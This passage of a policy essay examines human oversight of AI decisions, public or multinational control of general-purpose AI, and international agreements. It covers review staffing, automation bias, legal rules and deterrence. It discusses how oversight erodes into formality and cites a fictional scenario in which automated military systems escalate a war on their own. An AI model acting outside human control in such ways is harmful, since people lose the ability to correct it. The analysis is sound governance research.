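A fund changes what firms do only if their contributions depend on their conduct. If every developer pays the same amount each year, one that spends 1 million on a precaution is 1 million worse off. Contributions that rose with the number of jobs a firm automated would give it a reason to automate less. They would require no proof of injury or fault, so they would resemble a tax on automation more than liability.

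## Human oversight of important decisions

Human oversight applies when a bank, a hospital or an army acts on an AI system's recommendation. Safety rules for developers mostly apply earlier, before anyone uses the model, while courts and compensation funds deal with harm after it has happened. Oversight is one of the few remedies in the overviews that applies directly to deployers.

### What the overviews ask for

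Hendrycks and colleagues want people to stay involved in key decisions so that somebody double-checks the irreversible ones. Their account of the nuclear age includes an example. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a false alarm and did not pass it to his superiors, who would probably have launched a counterstrike.

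"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" includes a fictional story of automated warfare that shows how human oversight can disappear. Military leaders insist for years on keeping a "human in the loop", but they fear a surprise attack that leaves too little time to respond. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to do so, and they gradually give AI systems the power to retaliate. One day a system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes back, and automated forces on both sides escalate before anyone understands how the war began.

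Hendrycks and colleagues want the parties to coordinate against this. They urge nuclear-armed states to declare that only a human may order a launch, but otherwise do not explain how the parties should coordinate. A firm whose rivals have stopped checking their systems is tempted to stop too, like the generals in the story.

Bengio and colleagues would limit AI autonomy in key societal roles only until adequate protections are ready. For example, the limit on a system that ran a country's tax office would lapse once the system had proved safe, even if nobody could run the office without it.

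A firm's oversight can also weaken without disappearing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three human roles: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. Each arrangement needs fewer people than the one before. A firm could move from the first to the third for good reasons without ever deciding to give up control.

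### Twelve minutes or 36 seconds

People who review an AI system's recommendations need enough time to examine each case, information beyond the recommendation itself, the skill to judge it, and the authority to overrule it. They must also be free to disagree without penalty. For example, a loan officer who has to justify decisions only when they depart from the system's advice will learn to follow that advice.

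Human oversight requires enough reviewers to examine each decision properly. Suppose a proper review takes 12 minutes. One person can then review 40 cases in an eight-hour day, so a firm whose AI system makes 4,000 decisions a day needs 100 reviewers. If it employs only five, each must review 800 cases a day and has 36 seconds for each, though the firm can still truthfully say that a person reviewed every decision.

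If a reviewer costs 200 a day, proper review adds 5 to the cost of each decision and hurried review adds 0.25. The careful firm therefore spends 4.75 more per decision than a rival with five reviewers. As AI makes the rest of the process cheaper, review becomes a larger share of the total cost and the obvious place to save.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies provide some of the best measurements of this pressure, because programmers normally submit each change to a colleague for approval and the system records what happens. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

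The average active developer made 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total changes grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

The company filled most of the gap with automated reviewers. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. These figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

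Quality did not visibly suffer. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, but He and colleagues point out that their measures would miss many defects and code that is hard to maintain, so they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending for AI tools.

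Reviewers who looked at AI-written changes wrote about 9 per cent more comments on them than on comparable changes and took about 20 per cent longer to approve them. The weakness in oversight was the number of changes that no person reviewed, especially after the company began approving some automatically. This resembles Hendrycks's scenario, in which firms drop checks that rarely find problems.

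Public code repositories show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI accounted for it. Among "fleet operators", who direct many AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Much of this code supports AI research, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that automating such research could make AI advance faster than people can manage.

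*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most changes that people wrote with AI help without explicit review. Yet *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Both findings can be true if people work harder on the AI-written code they examine but leave more of it unexamined.

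### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Even reviewers with enough time may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A reviewer with 36 seconds per case is in a similar position, since disagreeing requires an investigation instead of a single click.

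Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that people cannot reliably do what such policies expect of them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions made the opposite mistake, often overruling an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning helped little and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

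The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more encouraging. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts performed a task from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Green himself reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of the errors of a tool that scores the risk to children.

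His conclusion is therefore too strong when the reviewers are experts who know the work and care about the result. It does apply to cheap, hurried review by people with little at stake, which competition favours.

Firms can improve review by having people record their own decision before they see the system's. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), this reduces over-reliance, but people prefer and trust designs that do not require it. The extra step also removes much of the time saving the firm bought the system for.

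Human reviewers can add mistakes as well as remove them, and this matters more as an AI system improves. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the system's errors but wrongly overrule 1 per cent of its correct decisions, they add more mistakes than they remove once its error rate falls below about 1.6 per cent.

| Share of all decisions | AI wrong in 2% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
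| Errors that reviewers miss | 0.80% | 0.40% |
| Correct decisions that reviewers overturn | 0.98% | 0.99% |
| Errors after review | 1.78% | 1.39% |

Review helps slightly in the first case and does harm in the second, although the reviewers are equally good in both. A firm that looked only at accuracy would be right to dismiss the reviewers once the system's error rate fell below about 1.6 per cent. Keeping people in charge after that point would require a reason other than AI's unreliability, such as preserving their ability to take over.

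### Whether reviewers keep their skills

A person who only approves a machine's work may gradually lose the ability to judge it. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search.

A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 to 22.4 per cent of 648. The doctors had apparently become worse at working unaided within months. But the study was not randomised, and a change in the patients or the season could explain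 part of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors' rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent, which did not differ significantly. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. Their rate without it afterwards, 36.3 per cent, was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each procedure.

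The two studies do not settle whether using AI erodes doctors' skill. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise, so a modest loss of skill could have gone undetected. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. The doctors also knew they were in a study of AI's effect on them, which may have kept them alert.

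Neither study tests the larger fear about enfeeblement. The doctors had all learned to work unaided before they used AI, and the studies covered only months or a few years. A generation that trains with AI from the start might never acquire that skill. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues on these grounds that hospitals must deliberately maintain pathologists' own expertise, because nobody can oversee a diagnosis without being able to make one. Requiring a pathologist's signature on each diagnosis would not maintain that expertise.

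### Three legal forms

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, others stress that staff may overrule the machine, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

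Green objects that, read literally, Article 22 stops applying as soon as any human takes part, which rewards companies for adding a person who approves everything. British regulators have tried to close this gap with guidance that a decision still falls under Article 22 if somebody has merely "rubber-stamped" it. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Another weakness is that the right to human intervention helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it after a decision has gone against them.

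Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies from the design stage. Developers of "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring, border control and decisions on public benefits, must build them so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty covers most of what a reviewer needs, but it sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is close to the double check that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

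These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and delayed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The European Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and many member states had not set up enforcement authorities.

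The explanation is plausible, since Article 14 is written in general terms and companies would otherwise have had to guess what satisfies it. But the delay weakens the article as a remedy for gradual automation, because firms will have reorganised more of their work around AI by the time the duties begin. The duties also largely won't apply to systems already on the market by then, unless their makers change the design significantly.

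California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is narrower and sets a more specific test. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or with other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person cannot do so, the employer may not use the system's output.

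National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer who sees in the file that the employee was on protected leave must reject the finding. This requirement is stricter than Article 22 because the reviewer has to find support for the decision. But the law does not define "primarily", and a reviewer may consult the same data that caused the system's error.

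The law is also much narrower than its first version, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, as well as independent contractors. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes Newsom's complaint that it burdened businesses "using even the most innocuous tools".

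Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* notes that California's new workplace laws mostly cover using AI to cut jobs or monitor staff, not to replace workers. SB 947 does not stop a manager from deciding to dismiss 200 clerks because software can do their work. Article 14 has a similar gap, since a company may automate its bookkeeping without using a system in any high-risk category.

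### When review becomes a formality

Green's most serious charge is that mandatory oversight can make matters worse by reassuring the public that a doubtful system is safe to use and by giving those who chose the system somebody else to blame. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, but he blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline.

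The five reviewers with 36 seconds per case could expect similar treatment after a serious error. Their employer would have saved the wages of 95 colleagues and could still name the person who approved the decision.

One reply is to review fewer cases, but more thoroughly. The same five people could give 200 randomly chosen cases a day the full 12 minutes each. If the system errs in 2 per cent of cases, they would examine about 20 errors in a five-day week, and about 40 if the error rate doubled, so they would soon notice the change. The firm could also plant cases with known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch, as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to test their screeners.

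Sampling shows how well the system works, but 95 per cent of the people harmed by its errors get no review. It therefore suits decisions that a firm can easily reverse on appeal, such as a refused refund. Someone still has to check every dismissal or operation.

Green proposes that government agencies prove that human oversight of an algorithm works before they adopt it. An agency would have to justify its use of the algorithm in writing and show by experiment, first with ordinary volunteers and then with its own staff, that people can oversee it and make better decisions with it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. The agency would keep monitoring afterwards, because behaviour changes. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards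 their earlier habits. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose timing and effectiveness need to be evaluated directly.

Requiring trials of the arrangement in advance would make it harder to blame a junior employee, because the agency's leaders would already have vouched for it. The requirement is easier to impose on public bodies than on private firms, which would lose months to trials while their rivals went ahead, unless a law bound them all. The trial results would also go out of date whenever the developer replaced the model.

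Green's proposal would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that require little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. That is sensible for each decision, but it leaves room for slow failure, because a country could approve thousands of such uses one at a time, each on good evidence, and become dependent on all of them together.

Staffing rules address the competitive pressure more directly. If a law limited each reviewer to 40 cases a day, every firm in the earlier example would need 100 reviewers and none could gain the advantage of 4.75 per decision. California already limits how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse. However, the right caseload would vary with the kind of decision, and inspectors can count cases more easily than they can measure attention. Firms outside the law's reach would also keep their advantage.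 He and colleagues suggest a milder version in which companies themselves set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

Lawmakers can also reserve some decisions for people. California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Another new law stops lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Such rules are relatively easy to enforce because the state already licenses these professions and can discipline their members. They also apply equally to competitors within the state.

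Even if a rule lets AI advise but not decide, a hurried doctor can adopt its advice and sign, which makes the doctor's decision a formality. To protect doctors' skills as well as patients, the rule would have to reserve some of the work for doctors too. For instance, it might require hospitals to have radiologists record their own reading of a fixed share of scans before seeing the AI's. This would be slower, and many radiologists would probably dislike it, but because every hospital would have to comply, none would lose patients to a faster one nearby that skipped this step.

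## Public control of general-purpose AI

Safety rules, liability and human oversight all leave the most capable models with companies that profit from selling them. Public control would replace those companies with one government, or several acting together. Hendrycks and colleagues think this "may eventually be necessary" to account for externalities, but they discuss the idea, including the comparison with the physics laboratory CERN, in a single short paragraph. Other proposals differ widely on who would own the models and who could still build them.

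### What a public owner could change

A single owner would end the race between the two developers in the earlier payoff table. Each firm gained by going fast, partly at its rival's expense. An owner of both would compare the totals, which are 20 if both are careful, 16 if one goes fast and 10 if both do, and would keep both careful without any fine or inspection.

A private monopolist could do the same, but public ownership makes a difference when harm falls on people outside the industry. Suppose a new model would earn its owner 30 but expose everyone else to an expected harm of 40. A company that owned the whole industry would release it, whereas a public body that counted both would not. But if ministers reward the body's managers for revenue, or for staying ahead of a rival country, they may release it too.

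Having fewer teams usually makes a race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the benefit depends on how hostile the remaining teams are to one another. Suppose five companies only mildly dislike losing to one another, with an enmity of 0.4, and the maximum capability, μ, is 1. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Now suppose two rival governments absorb the five companies, and each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster. Enmity rises to 1, and the risk is still 50 per cent even though nationalisation has removed three competitors. A joint project that included both governments would avoid this race.

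A public laboratory could also pause its work more easily than a company could. A company that stops work for a year still has to pay for its staff and data centres while customers move to a competitor. A public budget and a legal monopoly would remove this problem. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in August 2026 lasted weeks, but a public monopoly could hold a model back for years while schools, firms and regulators prepared for it. This ability to wait is the most useful feature of public control against gradual automation. It depends on the monopoly, because a public laboratory that waits while others continue falls behind.

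### Laboratories, utilities and shares

Public control can take several forms, and some of them would leave most decisions with private firms.

| Form | Who decides | What private firms may still do | Who uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory without a monopoly, like CERN | Member states | Build rival models | Researchers, and perhaps firms, in member states |
| Multinational consortium with a monopoly | Member states, through the consortium | Build narrow or smaller models | Member states, and firms they supply |
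| National project | One government, probably with its security agencies | Work as contractors, or build what the government permits | The armed forces and public agencies first |
| Public utility | Private owners, within limits that a regulator sets | Own and run the developer | Any customer who pays the regulated price |
| State shareholding | The company's board, with state influence that depends on its votes | Own the remaining shares and compete as before | The company's customers |

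CERN is good evidence that states can run a difficult scientific project together for decades, but it is a weaker precedent for controlling advanced AI because it has never had to stop anyone from competing. Its member states share the cost because a large particle accelerator is too expensive for most of them to build alone, and companies had little money to make from building rival ones. Several companies already pay to develop advanced AI themselves. CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available, but advanced AI has obvious military uses, and publishing a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of controlling it.

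Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a consortium of states that would be the only body allowed to train models with more than a set amount of computation. They suggested a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes a systemic risk. Member states would restrict exports of advanced chips, check one another's compliance and make cloud-computing companies block training runs above the limit. Companies could still build narrow systems, for example to read medical images or detect fraud.

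The consortium's researchers would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and redesign them so that people could understand and limit what they do. They would move on to more capable models only after proving a design safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in a guarded facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. The consortium would first produce scientific results, such as medical treatments, and share them with all members.

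Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralised research might be less inventive, and that a small network of laboratories could help but would be somewhat less secure. They also accept that the limit on computation would have to fall as training methods improve. At the rate that Bengio and colleagues estimated, three years of progress would let a developer match a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations using only about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. That is below the level at which European regulators consider a model general-purpose, so the consortium would have to police increasingly ordinary computing.

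*Taking control* (2023) argues that the consortium would give the world democratic oversight of powerful AI, and that innovation would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" judge it safe. But some of those leaders would represent undemocratic states. Hausenloy and colleagues expect many countries to join the ban but few to take part in the most advanced research. A small country might therefore give up its own AI development without any of its scientists seeing that research. The proposal does not address whether states would agree to such terms.

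A national project doesn't require agreement with other countries, but it may provoke them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared an American national project with the present approach of light regulation. They judged that the project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people could obtain dangerous models. But they also judged that the risks of war and lasting tyranny would both rise from medium to high, and that the risk of losing control of AI would stay high. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt AI development. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a government that nationalises its developers in order to win is still competing with other countries.

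Utility regulation leaves a developer in private hands but limits what it may earn. A regulator typically lets an electricity company recover its running costs plus a fair return on its capital. An AI company with running costs of 20, capital of 100 and a permitted return of 8 per cent could take in 28. It would gain little by rushing out a product, but it would have a reason to build more data centres, because doubling its capital would double its permitted profit from 8 to 16. Utilities must also usually serve every customer on equal terms. An AI utility could not turn away a firm for planning to dismiss its staff, and a lower price would make replacing them more attractive.

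Adam Thierer objects in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. This pattern is a reason to examine such calls carefully, but it does not prove them wrong. Many governments owned or closely regulated telephone networks for decades, with mixed results.

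### Power and accidents under state control

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves make some of the best arguments against public control. In their chapter on malicious use, they warn that governments may respond to terrorism by keeping AI in the hands of a trusted few, which would make a permanent tyranny possible. A ruler currently needs many willing officials to watch and police a population, but AI systems could do much of that work with far fewer people. They could also keep a regime running after a dictator's death, which is often when such regimes fall.

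The same chapter warns that companies could use AI to drown out citizens' voices, so private ownership is not a safe alternative in itself. Voters can at least dismiss a government, unlike a company's board. But a government already controls the police and the army. If it also owned the leading model, regulators might be unwilling to punish it, and many states restrict lawsuits against themselves.

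Public ownership doesn't necessarily make an organisation careful either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Chernobyl was a state project without international competitors when a badly prepared safety test destroyed one of its reactors in 1986. In 1979, poor maintenance and a procedural failure at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed at least 66 people.

State organisations also face pressures. An unprepared night shift ran the Chernobyl test because a grid controller had asked the plant to keep supplying electricity during the day. After the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. A guarded laboratory like the proposed consortium's would make a similar cover-up easier. But Hendrycks and colleagues cite aircraft carriers and air traffic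 control, which governments mostly run, as examples of dangerous operations that can avoid catastrophe. Training, honest reporting of errors and outside inspection probably matter more than who owns the organisation.

To guard against entrenched power, they propose that a democratically accountable body control any extremely dangerous system, subject to strong checks and balances. They do not design such a body, but parts of it have precedents. The American Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. A public AI laboratory would likewise need a separate inspector with its own staff, access to secret work and the power to stop a training run.

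Shared control is another possible check. Suppose each of five member states has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. The chance that the model goes ahead is 41 per cent if any one state can approve it alone, but one in 100,000 if all five must agree. However, unanimity also blocks useful models. If each state has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, 41 per cent of safe models will be rejected. Unanimity also protects less if all five rely on the same laboratory's tests, because the states will tend to make the same mistakes.

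Secrecy makes public accountability harder. A legislature could give some of its members access to the laboratory, as many do with intelligence agencies, and publish safety findings without the technical details. Most citizens would still have to trust people whose work they could not check.

### Firms that rent a public model

Suppose a government takes over all general-purpose AI and rents its model to the hundred firms in the earlier example. This ends the race between developers, but the pressure on deployers stays the same, because each firm still saves 3 by replacing its staff and bears only 0.05 of the loss it causes. The pressure would increase if the old fee included a profit of 1 for the developer and the government charged only its costs, because each firm would then save 4.

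A public owner would at least control the price and the terms of use. It could stop the replacement by adding 4.95 to the old fee, which would have the same effect as the charge in the earlier example. It could also forbid firms from using the model for certain work, or release new abilities slowly.

These powers depend on firms having no substitute. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable computers can use them. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a public model saves a firm 3 and a slightly older open model saves it 2.5, the firm will choose the open model when the public one costs 4.95 more. If a public laboratory paused for a year while others carried on, its customers could soon download open models with the abilities it was withholding.

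A worldwide ban on large training runs would prevent new open models from catching up, but nobody can recall the copies of existing ones that firms already have, many of which are good enough for routine office work. Hausenloy and colleagues worried little about models below their limit, and thought these models took only supervised actions. That was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, when some firms direct large numbers of AI agents.

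They also regard automation as one of the consortium's benefits. They expect that once the consortium had safe general-purpose systems, these could take over a large share of the economic tasks people do, and that members would divide the gains fairly. This could prevent poverty, but it would not preserve people's skills. A population that relied on one public model for most of its work might be as dependent as the people in the production web story, and a single fault could affect everyone at once.

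### From a shared laboratory to deterrence

By 2025 Hendrycks favoured a different approach, which he set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They mention a "CERN for AI" only as a variant of a strategy they reject, in which one project seeks a monopoly over advanced AI. Within each country, they prefer light legislation, such as compulsory testing and clearer liability, to nationalisation.

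Their main objection is to a proposed American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that satellites would reveal its data centres and that China would probably attack them rather than accept permanent inferiority. This is a serious objection to a project that excludes China, but China would have much less reason to attack a project it belonged to. Their only objection to the CERN variant is that it has attracted less interest from policymakers. They liken it to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected.

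Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on deterrence instead of a shared laboratory. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project, first by spying and hacking and in the worst case by bombing its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it could delay superintelligence without long treaty negotiations. Barnett and Scher doubt that it would be stable, because it works only while states can see and disrupt each other's projects. Deterrence would also do little about gradual automation, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to spare data centres that only serve consumers.

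They still warn that people could lose control through many small, sensible decisions to save time or money. Their remedy is AI systems that are loyal to their users, keep them informed and help them forecast the consequences of their decisions. But a system loyal to one of the hundred firms would correctly advise it to replace its staff. Better forecasts would not change that advice, because the firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model foresee the joint loss and automate anyway. The strategy also urges states to adopt AI quickly in their economies and armed forces, which would add to the pressure.

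The 2025 paper largely, but not completely, departs from the 2023 overview, which said only that public control might become necessary one day. The later paper ends with the hope that, after a period of growth and better relations, states could jointly supervise a slow and careful development of superintelligence. The 2023 overview presented joint development as a way to reduce competition between states, whereas the 2025 paper treats it as something they might try after competition has eased.

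### Public money in Europe and the United States

European politicians have mostly used the comparison with CERN to argue for more AI development. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European research council for AI that would pool resources as CERN does. In 2025 the Commission likened its planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI, to a CERN for AI. These plans could help universities and smaller companies, and pay for safety research that companies neglect. But they wouldn't require any existing developer to stop, so in Armstrong and colleagues' model they would add a team to the race.

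In the United States, the debate in 2026 was mainly about public ownership of shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June that he would propose a 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026), a public fund would hold half the shares of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It would pay dividends to Americans at first and later finance health care, education and housing. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* adds that the public would gain a say in how the companies are run. President Trump was also interested in public stakes. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* quotes him telling reporters that the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public".

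OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a much smaller stake of 5 per cent (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

The size of the stake would largely determine what the government could do with it. With half the votes in every leading American developer, a public fund could tell them all to slow down, much like the single owner in the payoff example. But if the fund also paid for schools and hospitals, those services would depend on the profits of automation, and slowing down would cut their budgets. A 5 per cent stake would create less dependence but give the government little control.

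The US government's investment in the chipmaker Intel shows how large its financial interest in a company can become. It paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of Intel in August 2025. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the holding was later worth as much as $61 billion, before a sharp fall in the share price reduced its value to about $41 billion. A government with a similar stake in an AI developer might hesitate to impose a safety rule that investors disliked. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the think tank the Cato Institute compares a government with such stakes to a referee with a stake in the teams. He also objects that Congress did not approve the investments.

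Governments can influence a company without owning any of it. In November, the board of the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House. Mint reports that Trump considered Huang essential to keeping America's lead over China in AI. Such state direction is meant to win the race, so it does not relieve competitive pressure.

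In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that many countries have already begun to nationalise AI through shareholdings, subsidies and public computing power. He would accept small public stakes as a way to share AI's profits. To stop governments from protecting their own investments, he would place the shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights and keep it apart from regulators. That would reduce the conflict of interest but give up most of the control. The fund could not make a developer wait, and it would have no say over how many people the developer's customers employ.

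## Agreements between countries

If one government slows its AI developers through regulation, liability or public ownership, a country that does not may take the lead. International agreements, which Hendrycks and colleagues propose, could reduce that risk. The terms such an agreement needs depend on whether its members would want to comply with it.

### Fear of a rival and the gain from cheating

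Suppose two nuclear-armed states are each deciding whether to let AI systems order a launch. Each gets a payoff of 10 if both keep people in charge and 4 if both automate. If only one automates, it gets 7, because it can respond faster but might start a war by mistake, and the other gets 0.

Neither state wants to cheat if the other holds back, since mutual restraint brings it 10 and automating alone brings 7. But a state that thinks its rival is only 50 per cent likely to hold back can expect 5 from restraint and 5.5 from automation, so it automates out of fear. If visits or credible declarations raised its confidence to 70 per cent, restraint would bring 7 and automation 6.1, so better information is enough to make this agreement work.

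Now suppose that automating alone is worth 12, because the faster side could win a war. Each state then does better by cheating, whatever it expects the other to do, as in the race between two developers, so reassurance does not help. The agreement needs a way to verify that members comply and a penalty for those that do not. A penalty above 2 would be enough if inspectors found every violation, and one above 4 if they found half.

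No court can fine a great power, so other members usually punish a violation by ceasing to comply themselves or by cutting off trade and technology. This deters a violator only if the other members find out in time. Nuclear negotiators use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb once it stopped complying. Inspectors who visit every three months can raise the alarm early if breakout takes a year, but they might arrive too late if an AI developer could build a decisive lead in two months.

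Control of nuclear launch is probably closer to the case in which reassurance is enough. Advanced AI in general looks more like the case in which it is not, at least if leaders believe that the winner takes everything. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports President Trump's view that "Whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI.

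### Understandings, standards and treaties

The overviews mention three forms of agreement. One is an informal understanding, which leaders can reach in one conversation without parliamentary approval. It can calm a rival's fears, but a government can also drop it quickly and with few consequences.

Technical standards let governments compare each other's promises. If American and Chinese laboratories test the same model for hacking ability and get different results, neither government can tell whether the other's models stay within an agreed limit. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A treaty would be hard to write without common tests, which would be useful even if no treaty were signed.

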